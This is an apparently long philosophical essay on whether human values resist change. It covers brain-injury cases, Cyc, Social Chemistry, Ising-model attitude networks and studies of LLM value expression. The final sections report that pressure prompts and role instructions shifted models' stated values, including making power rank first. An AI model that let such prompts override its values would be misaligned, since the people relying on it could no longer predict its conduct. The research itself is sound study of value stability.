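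Injury can have a similar effect. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, helps people use emotion in making decisions. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had been a successful accountant and family man until surgeons removed a tumour from this region when he was 35. His intelligence remained well above average, but he lost his savings in a business with a disreputable partner, could not keep a job and went through two divorces.

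Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later tested what EVR knew about social life. He could think of several ways to handle an awkward situation, predict how each would turn out and reason about moral dilemmas, all at least as well as healthy people. He still had principles and could apply them on paper, but they no longer guided his life. He is only one patient, and his decisions were more often ruinous than immoral, so his case is better evidence that someone can know how to act well and still not do it than that an injury can make a good man bad.

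In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex before they were 16 months old. Both lied and stole and seemed to feel no remorse, and unlike EVR, both reasoned about moral questions at the level of a child. With only two cases, any conclusion is tentative, but EVR may have kept his principles because he had decades to learn them before his brain was damaged. If so, a person needs this part of the brain to acquire moral knowledge but not to recite it afterwards.

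However, brain injury in adulthood can alter some moral judgements. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported on six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The patients answered most questions as other people do, but they were unusually willing to approve of directly killing one person to save several others. One dilemma asked whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers would not find the people hiding with it. An act that many people find unthinkable, in Frankfurt's sense, had become an option to weigh. The patients may still have remembered the rule against killing and understood that breaking it would save more people, but they seem to have lost the horror that normally leads people to refuse.

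A change of this kind can sometimes be undone. In 2003, Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old teacher who began to collect child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He knew that this was wrong and tried to hide it. Doctors found a large tumour pressing on the front of his brain, and the urges went away after surgeons removed it. Months later the urges and the tumour both returned, and a second operation ended the urges again. The timing makes it unlikely that the urges came from changes in his principles.

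The modest version of the core view would be hard to defend if disease could remove one value and leave a person's other concerns unchanged. The teacher's case comes closest to this, but he may have kept the value and lost the ability to hold back an impulse that violated it. Frontotemporal dementia is even less selective, since a patient who stops caring about honesty has usually also lost interest in manners, other people's feelings and his own future. This suggests that conduct we attribute to separate values depends on some of the same emotional abilities, so a person may lose several values at once without giving up any of them individually.

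### Whether families still see the same person

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys the ability to move. The relatives, who were best placed to notice changes, described how the patient's memory, personality, moral character and other abilities had changed. They also answered questions about identity, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger and whether he was still the same person underneath.

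Strohminger and Nichols found that relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia reported more change in the patient's identity than those who cared for someone with Alzheimer's or ALS. Changes in moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, predicted this perceived change better than anything else did. Memory loss had no measurable effect once they took the other changes into account. A man who forgets his wedding may still seem like himself to his wife if he still cares about her.

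This fits the idea that values are central to who a person is, but it is evidence about how relatives see patients. The relatives described the past from memory, after what may have been years of hard care, and someone who feels hurt by a patient may be quicker both to call him dishonest and to say that he is no longer the same person. The philosopher Kevin Tobia found a related bias in the same year. He gave people a story like that of Phineas Gage, the railway foreman who was said to have become a different man after an iron rod went through his head. People were more inclined to say that the man was no longer the same when he had changed from kind to cruel than from cruel to kind. The relatives' reports may therefore partly reflect disapproval.

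The relatives' answers show what people ordinarily count as keeping one's values. The patients Mendez interviewed could still say what was right and wrong, but relatives seem to judge whether a patient has kept his values by how he treats people, rather than by whether he still condemns theft.

### The record and the dispositions

False feedback and brain damage act on different parts of what we call a value. In the table, "the record" means anything a person can consult about her values, including a form, a memory of what she said, or a rule she can recite.

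| | False feedback | Brain damage in an adult |
|---|---|---|
| What it alters first | The record | Dispositions to feel and act |
| What often survives | Other answers and wider loyalties | Knowledge of moral rules |
| What a questionnaire would show | A change, part of which fades within a week | Perhaps no change |
| What her conduct would show | Largely untested | Often a marked change |

The two kinds of case differ enough to show that neither part guarantees the other, though the contrast isn't perfect. Answering a questionnaire is itself a minor form of conduct, and false feedback changed people's later answers, so it must have affected some disposition. Koenigs's patients gave different verdicts and presumably also acted differently.

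EVR's case bears on the dispute about whether values are stored. A representationalist can say that EVR still had his principles but could no longer use them, which fits his test results well. A superficialist would say that he kept the dispositions to talk about good conduct but lost most of the others, so he now held his old values only in part. Both descriptions fit the facts. The case does count against the view that a stored rule is enough for having a value in full, because EVR's rules were available to him but made little difference to how he lived. In Brandom's terms, such a patient can say "I should", attributing the commitment to himself, but his "I shall" no longer leads to action.

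It also matters for how researchers detect a change. If the nurse accepted a false survey answer, an interviewer who called the next day might conclude that she had become less honest, when only her opinion of one statement had changed. If she had early frontotemporal dementia, she might sincerely tell the same interviewer that nobody should ever lie to a patient. The widow's daughter, who visits every evening, would be much more likely to notice that something was wrong.

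## How large the web of unstated commitments is

Nobody has a complete list of what the nurse would and wouldn't do for the sake of honesty, and its length would depend on what we counted. We could count the situations on which she has a settled verdict, measure the length of the shortest description that reproduces all those verdicts, or count the parts of her honesty that someone could change one at a time. These figures may differ by a factor of many millions. The numbers here are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities in a real person.

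### A billion verdicts from 31 numbers

Suppose whether the nurse thinks a lie is wrong can depend on the answers to thirty yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient asked directly, whether he will remember the answer, and whether the secret is a pleasant one. The answers can combine in 2³⁰ ways, giving about 1.07 billion situations. If she judged one every second without sleeping, she would need 34 years to judge them all.

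She might still decide all of them in a simple way. Give each feature a weight, which is positive if it counts against the lie and negative if it helps to excuse it. Then add up the weights of the features that are present:

The lie is wrong if *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *w₃₀x₃₀* ≥ *t*

Each *x* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, each *w* is a weight, and *t* is the threshold the total has to reach. Thirty weights and a threshold make 31 numbers, which would be enough to decide all 1.07 billion cases.

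The number of verdicts is easy to inflate. If we add whether the curtains are blue as a 31st feature, the number doubles, although the nurse doesn't care about curtains. Schwitzgebel's billion beliefs about beer come from the same kind of multiplication. Some combinations are also impossible, such as a patient who is asleep and asks a question. And the formula may include verdicts she is only ready to reach, which on Audi's distinction she does not yet hold. But leaving out the doubtful cases may not shrink the number much. If every weight is 1 and the threshold is 16, she still has 773 million settled verdicts even if she has no settled view when the weights add up to 15 or 16.

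The description gets longer if features interact. A weighted sum assumes that each feature counts the same whatever else is true, which seems wrong for the nurse. She may think it kinder to lie to a patient who will forget the answer if the truth would make the patient grieve again. But if the lie is about who took money from the patient's purse, the patient's forgetting makes the lie worse. To capture this, we need an extra number for each combination of features that matters in its own right.

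| What can affect the verdict | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Each feature separately | 31 |
| Every pair of features as well | 466 |
| Every group of three as well | 4,526 |
| Every possible combination | 1,073,741,824 |

The description in the last row is as long as a list of the verdicts. The nurse could not have learned such a list. If she had judged ten cases a day for forty years, she would have met about one in 7,000 of the situations, and she could not have worked out the rest from those verdicts. Nobody else could predict what she would do in a new case either, so it would be odd to call her honest. Her verdicts must therefore follow some pattern that can be described more briefly than by listing them, though the description may be much longer than 31 numbers.

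### Parts that can change separately

Even a complete description of the nurse's verdicts would not show how many parts of her honesty could change separately. Two nurses could give the same verdict in all 1.07 billion situations, one by using the formula and the other through a thousand habits, each for a different kind of patient, that happen to agree with it. The shortest description of their verdicts would be the same. But the dementia specialist could change the second nurse's habit with confused patients without affecting the other 999.

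The first nurse can't change so selectively. If all her weights are 1 and her threshold is 16, ceasing to care about one feature changes about 78 million of her verdicts, or 7 per cent. She can't alter just one verdict by changing only one of her 31 numbers.

Counting the words people use for their values would not give the number of parts either, because one word can cover several values. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, describes three people who all try to be honest. One attends to how a statement feels in her body and whether she can fully endorse it. Another considers whether listeners might take his words more strongly than he intended. The third tries to back up her statements with rigorous methods. The speaker treats these as three values and records each on its own "values card". A nurse might have all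 three, and could lose the concern about how listeners take her words while keeping the other two.

It is also possible that a value has no parts of its own. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), a philosophical essay, argues that a human value is made up of many elements of the mind that also serve other purposes. A friendship, for example, consists partly of a readiness to notice the friend in the street and partly of skills that work best in the friend's company. These elements can repair the friendship if the two drift apart, as when one notices the other walking past and starts to care again. If the nurse's honesty is like this, it includes her habit of opening the chart and her ability to notice a misleading phrase, both of which also help her to be a careful nurse.

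The essay relies on examples rather than experiments, and it allows that some values are more self-contained. Someone who values parliamentary government wants a parliament to settle new questions, whatever it decides. A nurse could similarly hold that staff should settle hard cases in a meeting with the family. This commitment would cover the request to play the recording to the widow, and every similar request, without giving the nurse a verdict on any of them, so a count of her verdicts would miss it.

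### Forty years of writing down common sense

The best-known attempt to write down what people leave unstated is Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his colleague Mary Shepherd started in 1984. They wanted to give a computer the knowledge that writers assume every reader has, such as the fact that people have to be awake to eat. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had about a million handwritten assertions, which used roughly 100,000 concepts. Lenat and Marcus (2023) reported in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that it had tens of millions of assertions after four decades and 2,000 person-years of work.

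Cyc's staff looked through random pieces of text for places where the writer had relied on the reader's knowledge. One example was "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that the wet head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then stated this knowledge as generally as they could without making it false in ordinary cases, so "horses have heads" might become "animals have heads".

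Lenat called the exact number of assertions in Cyc a red herring, since one general rule can replace many specific statements. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and the staff could have entered a million statements like "surgeons are rarely masons." Instead, they entered about a thousand, like "surgeons are doctors," and a general rule that occupations are otherwise more or less unconnected. For living things, a single rule made about a hundred million assertions unnecessary. According to Lenat and Marcus, one step of reasoning from all of Cyc's assertions could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, and a few more steps could produce trillions of trillions.

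So in Cyc, as in the nurse's formula, a fairly short description yields an enormous number of verdicts. But Cyc could not derive many of these consequences in practice. Its general method for deriving them ran out of time on more than a million questions in a row, and about ten years before the 2023 paper the staff switched it off. They relied instead on more than a thousand faster methods for particular kinds of problem. By Levi's standard, a person who was certain of Cyc's assertions would be committed even to the consequences that Cyc could not derive.

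Most of the assertions also hold only by default. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, except during heart surgery. Exceptions like this are the kind Brandom describes. Cyc's staff handled them by assigning assertions to contexts, such as a wedding or a supermarket, and added new contexts as they went.

Lenat and Marcus suggest that some knowledge, such as what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, may be impossible to express even in English. This knowledge seems similar to the capacities Searle put in his Background. They also want a trustworthy machine to follow explicit principles such as not lying, but they acknowledge that such principles conflict, for example when a lie would spare someone needless hurt, and that people will never all agree on them.

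Cyc did not achieve what Lenat had hoped. In 1995, he expected the handwritten store to let the system learn by reading. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a blog post, quotes the writer Yuxi Liu's conclusion that this breakthrough never came. In *Cyc*, Liu puts the cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes a lukewarm reception outside the company that owned Cyc, possibly because the system was closed to outsiders.

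Cyc's size is therefore a poor estimate of how much people leave unstated. No one showed that the store was complete, and its staff aimed to build it quickly rather than make it as short as possible. Most of what they wrote was also about things like heads and barns rather than what matters to people. Still, the nurse's honesty depends on such knowledge, because she could not recognise "he's on his way" as a lie unless she knew that dead people don't visit.

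### A quarter of a million everyday norms

For *Social Chemistry 101*, a later project about right and wrong, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from an advice column, a set of short stories and two internet forums where people confess things or ask whether they behaved badly. They paid online workers to write one to five rules of thumb for each situation. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules included that people shouldn't injure others, that people shouldn't steal, and that it is OK to want revenge.

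The result was 292,000 rules, 260,000 of them unique. Two differently worded rules can express the same norm, so the count doesn't show that almost every situation calls for new norms. The count also depends on how general the rules are. Forbes and colleagues wanted rules that would apply to several situations, so they preferred "It is rude to be selfish" to a rule about sharing macaroni cheese with a younger brother. If they had asked for more specific rules, they would presumably have collected more.

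They also tested whether language models, programs that learn patterns from text, could write suitable rules for situations the models had not seen. Human raters scored each rule's relevance from 1 to 3. The best model averaged 2.78, compared with 1.25 for rules picked at random. The norms must therefore have enough of a pattern for a model to extend them to new cases.

But the collection did not supply most of that pattern by itself. One model, GPT-2 XL, scored 2.53 when it had first learned from a large body of ordinary text. When it learned only from the situations and rules, it scored 1.37, barely better than chance. A quarter of a million norms were of little use to a program without the background that helps a reader understand them. (This says little about how well a person could use the rules, since a person already has that background.)

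Forbes and colleagues restricted the project to norms in English-speaking North America. The collection also gives no way to choose between conflicting rules, which is the choice the nurse faces with the widow. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that many of the situations had only a few rules, and that most of these had rules for only one side of the question. Its researchers had to add rules by hand, often by reversing a judgement, before they could use the collection to explain why individuals disagree.

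Liwei Jiang and colleagues later combined these norms with other collections to make 1.7 million examples of moral judgements, and used them in 2021 to train a model called Delphi. The public soon found that rewording a question could change some of Delphi's verdicts. The additional examples did not capture everything people use to recognise that two differently worded questions are the same.

### Whether values can be made simpler

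Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argues that no short description captures what people value. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines a machine that brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far away. The machine grants the request by making the building explode, which throws her body clear. He could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries, and every correction would leave something else out. A human rescuer would need none of these instructions, because he would already care about most of the things the man cares about.

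Yudkowsky thinks people's values are complicated because evolution gave them many separate desires, rather than a single desire to leave descendants. In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), he argues that leaving out even one value could ruin a future built on all the others. Similarly, dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly does not reach someone nine-tenths like the person you wanted. If only the dislike of boredom were missing, the future might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever.

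His examples make it plausible that a one-line description of our values would leave out a great deal, but they don't show how long a full description would be. The phone number comparison supports the idea that every part matters, but a phone number has only ten digits, so the comparison doesn't suggest that there are many parts. The mother's rescue shows how much a wish leaves out when the listener shares no background with the speaker. A listener who already understood people well might need a much shorter instruction.

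Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes about artificial intelligence, argues in *Value systematization* that people sometimes come to see their existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Someone who objects to many separate things people do to nature may become an environmentalist, and a child who loves to win games may become an adult who wants to achieve great things. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for welfare.

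Ngo thinks that people who simplify their values in this way have to balance simplicity against conservatism, by which he means keeping the values and goals they already have. Suppose the nurse decides that all her views about lying follow from one principle, that she should never leave a patient with a belief that would make him feel betrayed if he learned the truth. This explains why the surprise party is harmless. But the widow will never learn the truth, or will forget it within ten minutes, so the principle seems to allow "he's on his way". The nurse can then accept the lie, or keep her old view that it is wrong and add an exception to the principle.

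If she accepts the lie, she has replaced part of her honesty, not just described it more briefly. So Yudkowsky could be right that people's present values are complex, and Ngo could be right that some people exchange them for simpler ones. Her principle also moves some of the complexity from her values to her knowledge, because she now has to know what makes patients feel betrayed. Ngo similarly says that simple values may require more complicated strategies.

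He doesn't claim that everybody systematizes. People rarely try to unify their tastes in food, and he thinks the urge is strongest in morality. Even there, the urge seems to vary between groups. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes asking people why certain offensive but harmless acts were wrong. Students at the University of Pennsylvania justified their verdicts easily, often by appeal to harm, but working-class adults a few blocks away were often baffled that Haidt wanted a reason.

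Values can also become narrower. One of Ngo's examples is a person who starts out caring about friendship in general and ends up caring mainly about a few friends. The nurse might likewise start with a general rule against lying and, over thirty years, come to care mostly about a few kinds of lie that she has seen do damage. A description of her honesty might be no shorter as a result, because each kind of lie may have its own exceptions.

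### What a genome can hold

The size of the genome limits how much of this could be innate. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values, so it carries at most two bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The total is at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. People carry two copies of the genome, but the second adds little because the two are so similar.

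The genome's capacity of 775 megabytes limits the length of any description of innate values it can hold, but a short description can settle a great many cases. A list giving a yes-or-no verdict for every combination of 32 binary features would take about 537 megabytes and would fit. A list for 33 features would take twice as much and would not fit, but a formula with 34 numbers could settle all the same cases and take up almost no room. The true limit on innate values must be far lower than 775 megabytes, because the genome also has to provide for the liver, the immune system and the rest of the body.

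A short genetic description can also rely on the child's surroundings, much as Cummins's directions relied on the layout of the streets. Genes that lead a baby to become attached to whoever looks after it don't have to specify that person's face, and what the baby then learns about that person is not in the genome.

The genome therefore sets no limit on what people learn. The nurse's views about placebos and test results come in large part from teachers, colleagues and patients. The memory of one widow's face might affect the nurse's conduct for the rest of her career. Her brain and lifespan limit how much she can learn, but we can't tell from those limits how much of what she has learned has become part of her honesty.

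### The number that matters for resisting change

Whether values resist editing depends mainly on how many of their parts can change separately and how those parts affect each other. A large number of verdicts offers no protection if they all depend on one rule. Values that take a long time to describe may also be vulnerable, because a single injury might disrupt everything in the description.

Suppose each part of a nurse's honesty has a one-in-ten chance of changing during a hard year on the ward. A nurse whose honesty depends on a single rule has a one-in-ten chance of losing all of it. Another nurse, whose honesty consists of a thousand habits that change independently, will almost certainly lose between 70 and 130 of them and has practically no chance of losing them all. Both nurses lose a tenth of their honesty on average. The second nurse is much less likely to lose all her honesty,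 but each of her habits is just as likely to change as the first nurse's rule.

The parts may also restore one another, as they do in the friendship described in *Ah Motiva 2*. If the second nurse starts lying to confused patients, her habits with everyone else might make her uncomfortable enough to stop. Or the lying might spread to other patients who are unlikely to find out. We can't predict which would happen from the number of parts alone.

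The number of separate parts may also depend on what causes the change. The same nurse could have many when someone argues with her, but very few when frontotemporal dementia damages an emotional response that hundreds of her habits share.

To count the parts, researchers would have to change one and then check which of her other verdicts changed. They would have to ask about each case repeatedly, because her answers vary anyway. In the sampling model, a lasting change in one consideration lowered the chance that she says "tell her" from 82 to 67 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to ask her about 130 times before the change and 130 times after. For a thousand verdicts, that is 260,000 questions. Long before the end, she would be repeating remembered answers or changing her mind because the questions had made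 her think.

The experiments with false feedback changed only a few answers, and much of the effect soon faded. The effects of brain injuries last longer, but researchers can't choose where the injuries occur and seldom have detailed records of the person's earlier verdicts. It would also be wrong to damage a nurse's honesty on purpose to see what else changed. Even if she agreed, researchers could not completely undo the first change before trying a second.

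## How value stability can be modelled, in people and in language models

We can't change one part of the nurse's honesty and watch what happens to the rest, but we can model her honesty and test whether people behave as the model predicts. Four models cover most of what defenders and critics of deep values have in mind. In a fixed-ranking model, she consults the same ordering of values every time. In a baseline-with-noise model, her answers vary around a settled disposition. In a sampling model, she answers from whichever considerations come to mind. In a network model, her commitments support one another, so each is hard to change while the others stay the same.

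| | Fixed ranking | Baseline with noise | Sampling from considerations | Network of commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Same order at every interview | Answers vary, but an old answer predicts the next one as well as a recent answer does | Single answers vary, but their proportions stay the same | Long stability, with occasional shifts of several commitments together |
| Trade | She never sells a higher value for a lower one | Her price varies from day to day around a steady average | Her price depends on what the offer brings to mind | She gives up an isolated commitment for less than a well-supported one |
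| Argument | It can change her view of the facts but not her ranking | It moves her briefly | It has a lasting effect only if it adds or changes a consideration | A weak one does little, and a strong one may move a whole cluster |
| Outside alteration | She rejects a false record of her answers | She may accept it, then drifts back | She finds reasons for it, then drifts back as they fade from mind | Her other commitments pull the altered one back, or it pulls them along |

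The fixed ranking model fits the evidence worst, because it doesn't account for the yearly changes in Dutch adults' scores on Schwartz's values or for people's readiness to accept reversed answers as their own in the choice blindness experiments. Flaws in the questionnaire could explain the changing scores, but not why people argued for positions they had never taken. The baseline and sampling models both fit the panel surveys, and both could be true.

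None of the four models predicts the anger of settlers and refugees when researchers added money to a peace deal. In these models, a payment can at worst fail to persuade. We could add the assumption that taking money changes what the compromise means to people, which is probably right, but the anger would then be explained by that assumption rather than by the model.

### How commitments could hold one another in place

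The network model comes from research on attitudes. *Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2016) treats an attitude as a "causal attitude network", a set of beliefs, feelings and actions towards one object that influence each other. Its example is a voter named Bob, who decides in 2008 that Barack Obama is honest. This makes Bob more likely to think that Obama is moral and cares about people like him. Later, Bob also judges Obama to be intelligent, competent and a good leader, begins to feel hope and pride, and puts a sticker on his car. Similar reactions form tight clusters, with only a few links between clusters, so Bob could doubt Obama's competence without doubting his kindness.

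An older view was that Bob's reactions agree because a single underlying attitude causes them all, just as two thermometers in a room agree because both respond to the air temperature. Warming one thermometer in your hand doesn't change the other. But if Bob's reactions influence each other directly, changing one should also change its neighbours.

To make the idea exact, Dalege and colleagues borrow the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. Each reaction *i* has a state *xᵢ*, which is +1 if the person endorses it and −1 if not. Every combination of states has an energy:

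*H*(*x*) = −Σ *τᵢxᵢ* − Σ *wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ*

The first sum covers all the reactions, and the second covers all the linked pairs. The threshold *τᵢ* (tau) measures how inclined the person is to endorse reaction *i* regardless of the others, and *wᵢⱼ* is the strength of the link between *i* and *j*. A positive link lowers the energy when two reactions agree and raises it when they differ, so an inconsistent attitude has a high energy. The probability of a combination is

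P(*x*) = exp(−*H*(*x*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of exp(−*H*) over all possible combinations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. People can have inconsistent attitudes in this model, but they have them less often.

Bob's reactions all concern one politician, so it is a further assumption that the equations also hold for the nurse's commitments. Take her commitment not to tell the widow that her husband is on his way. Suppose it has *k* neighbours, such as her commitments not to invent test results and to admit her own mistakes. She holds all of them, each link has a strength of 0.5, and the dementia specialist's arguments push on the commitment with a force *h*, which is negative because they count against it. For simplicity, the commitment has no threshold of its own. The part of the energy that involves this commitment is −(0.5*k* + *h*) if she keeps it and +(0.5*k* + *h*) if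 she reverses it. The rest of the energy is the same either way and cancels out, which leaves

P(reversal) = 1 / (1 + exp(2(0.5*k* + *h*)))

| Supporting neighbours | No push (*h* = 0) | Push of −1 | Push of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |

Under a push of −1, a commitment with one neighbour has about a 73 per cent chance of being reversed at any given moment, and one with four neighbours about a 12 per cent chance. The specialist's argument and the commitment's own strength are the same in both cases, so all of the extra resistance comes from the additional neighbours. With four neighbours, the nurse would give the opposite answer about one time in eight.

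A commitment with no neighbours could be just as resistant if it had a high threshold. A threshold of 2 has the same effect as four links of 0.5, so a push of −1 would again reverse the commitment 12 per cent of the time. A defender of a core could say that this threshold makes a value deep. Someone would have to change a commitment's neighbours to find out which source of resistance it has. If two of the four neighbours reversed, they would cancel out the other two, and the chance of reversal would rise from 12 to 88 per cent, whereas a commitment that relied on its own threshold would stay at 12 per cent.

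The neighbours are fixed in the table, but they can change too. Dalege and colleagues give an example with three of Bob's judgements, that Obama is competent, intelligent and a good leader. Each starts with a threshold of 0.3, and an argument against Obama's competence lowers the competence threshold to −0.3. The probability that Bob now doubts Obama's competence is 0.62 if the links between the judgements have a strength of 0.1, and 0.38 if they have a strength of 1.

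Part of that difference existed before anyone argued with him. According to the same equations, Bob would have doubted Obama's competence 33 per cent of the time with the weak links and 15 per cent with the strong ones. The argument added nearly 30 percentage points with weak links and just over 20 with strong ones, so strong links made him more resistant, but by less than the final difference.

Strong links also change what happens when an argument succeeds. With weak links, Bob doubts only Obama's competence 24 per cent of the time and rejects all three judgements 11 per cent of the time. With strong links, he rejects one judgement alone only 2 per cent of the time, but rejects all three 33 per cent of the time. If the nurse's commitments work like this, strong links between them make her less likely to lose one alone and more likely to lose them all together.

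In the original model, the links are given. *The Learning Ising Attitude Model (LIAM)* adds a rule for how they form, based on Hebbian learning, in which links between things that are active together grow stronger. In this version, paying more attention to a subject gradually makes a person's reactions to it more consistent.

### Whether changing one opinion changes others

The best evidence for the network model comes from election surveys. In *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength*, Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2017) used data on 18,795 Americans from the nine presidential elections between 1980 and 2012. For each of the two main candidates at each election, they estimated separate networks for people with low, medium and high interest in the campaign, giving 54 networks. To measure how connected a network was, they calculated the average length of the shortest path between two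 reactions, counting strong links as short. The average was 2.44 for the least interested groups and 1.80 for the most interested.

Groups whose networks had longer paths, and so weaker connections, gave less stable ratings of a candidate from before the election to after it (a correlation of −0.66). Their ratings also predicted their votes less well (−0.71). The network model predicts both results, but each network describes a group of people rather than one mind, and nobody tried to change anyone's opinion. Careless answers could also explain much of the pattern, because people who don't care about a campaign may answer partly at random. That would weaken the links between their answers and make their ratings less stable, even if none of their reactions influenced any other.

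A better test is to change one opinion and see whether related opinions change too. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, did this in survey experiments with members of the public and political elites. They found that one attitude could change without related ones changing, even in people whose opinions fitted together well. After the nine corrections in the article's *Errata*, the combined effect on untargeted opinions is still small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

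Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt are more optimistic in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*. They used networks to predict which other attitudes should change when one does, and by how much, and registered their predictions before running two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each. But *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* cites their work alongside Coppock and Green's as evidence that changes spread only weakly. It suggests that people may find the consequences of a new belief too hard to work out, which in Levi's terms would leave them committed to more than they have worked out.

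A central position in the network doesn't seem to make an attitude harder to change by argument either. Brandt and Vallabha (2023) reported this in *Inter-attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, after trying to persuade 890 American conservatives and about 2,600 liberals by reframing political messages in moral terms. However, central attitudes do tend to last longer when nobody is trying to change them, and people react more negatively to arguments against them.

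Simulations can't settle whether people have deep values that resist change. *Consolidation and change* uses an Ising model of American beliefs about inequality and finds that changing a central attitude shifts many others, but the model assumes that attitudes influence one another. *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics* shows that such a model can reproduce at least six known findings about political beliefs, including the tendency for a change in one belief to spread to others. This makes the model plausible, but a model with adjustable links can fit many findings after the fact.

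In most of these experiments, political opinions behaved more like thermometers than like Bob's judgements. The nurse's commitments about lying may influence each other more than her opinions on tax and immigration do, because they share a subject. Bardi and colleagues' finding that neighbouring values tend to gain importance together fits this, but a new job or a new baby could also have raised both values at once. To find direct links between values, researchers would have to change one without changing its causes.

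### Changing what a language model reads

Language models make that kind of experiment easier. A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights. Its developers adjust them during training, first so that the model predicts text well and then so that it answers questions the way they want. Researchers can copy the weights, alter the copy and ask both versions the same questions as often as they like.

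They can also change how the model answers without changing its weights, by editing the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. The effect of a prompt normally ends with the conversation, while a change to the weights affects every later conversation. For the nurse, a new prompt would be something like hearing that the widow's daughter is in the next room, and retraining would be more like a brain injury or ten years on a different ward. Here, saying that a language model ranks honesty above loyalty only describes its answers.

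*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on conflicts between Schwartz's values. In one scenario, a country plans a project that would make it dominant in its region but devastate the environment downstream. Each model answered 1,440 questions based on 36 such scenarios, and another model, GPT-4o, scored the answers.

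Some prompts pressured the models by demanding an immediate, binding choice and forbidding compromise. Under these prompts, security rose in priority and hedonism fell in all ten models. Achievement rose in nine, and tradition and stimulation each fell in nine.

Other prompts invited the models to criticise a value. GPT-4o scored how far each answer endorsed the value, from −2 to +2.

| Value under criticism | Average score | Models that scored zero or above |
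|---|---|---|
| Universalism | +0.79 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.57 | 10 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.24 | 5 of 10 |
| Security | +0.03 | 5 of 10 |
| Achievement, conformity, hedonism, power, stimulation, tradition | Below zero | None |

So the prompts could turn all ten models against six values, but none of them against universalism or self-direction. Only five stayed positive about benevolence, which includes honesty in Schwartz's scheme. "Turn against" is too strong for power and conformity, because their average scores were slightly negative even when the prompts invited praise. Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary threshold, since a score could fall a long way and still be positive. And a model could list the drawbacks of tradition on request and still value it.

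Models did not always hold to the values they defended when they were put under pressure. All ten models defended self-direction against criticism, but it tended to lose priority when they had to choose at once. Achievement gained priority under pressure, although every model would criticise it on request. The nurse could show a similar pattern if she defended honesty in every argument but still told the widow a comforting lie at four in the morning.

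Assigning a role had a larger effect. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues asked models to argue for one side of a conflict, then for neither, then for the other. Support for the value being tested fell in that order in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. They also told two of the models to act as someone governed by a single supreme principle. The value named in the instruction then ranked first every time, even when it was power, which had previously ranked ninth in one model and last in the other. An actor could also put power first without caring about it, so these results are weak evidence of what a model would do without the instruction.

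In another study from the same month, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Individual answers varied around a narrow core, which resembles a baseline with noise. In 11 of the 21 models they describe in detail, the answers varied less than those of people in any single country. But a country's variation comes from disagreement among many people, so a single model's repeated answers would be better compared with one person's. The researchers also report that a prompt is enough to shift some values, while others require a change to the weights.

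### Questionnaires and choices

A model's answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models Schwartz's questionnaire and also had them choose between actions expressing different values in 3,000 situations from online requests for advice. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was only 0.32 for the models, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who did both tasks.

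The models' stated values, as measured by the questionnaire, were less stable than their choices. Across five wordings of the instructions, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3 per cent and choices by 2.5 per cent. The models also made almost identical choices to one another, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair, whereas correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

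The models may have agreed partly because of the options, which two language models had written. If the benevolent option was usually the best advice, any sensible adviser would tend to choose it, whatever their own priorities. The people's average choices also matched the models' almost perfectly (0.99), which fits this explanation.

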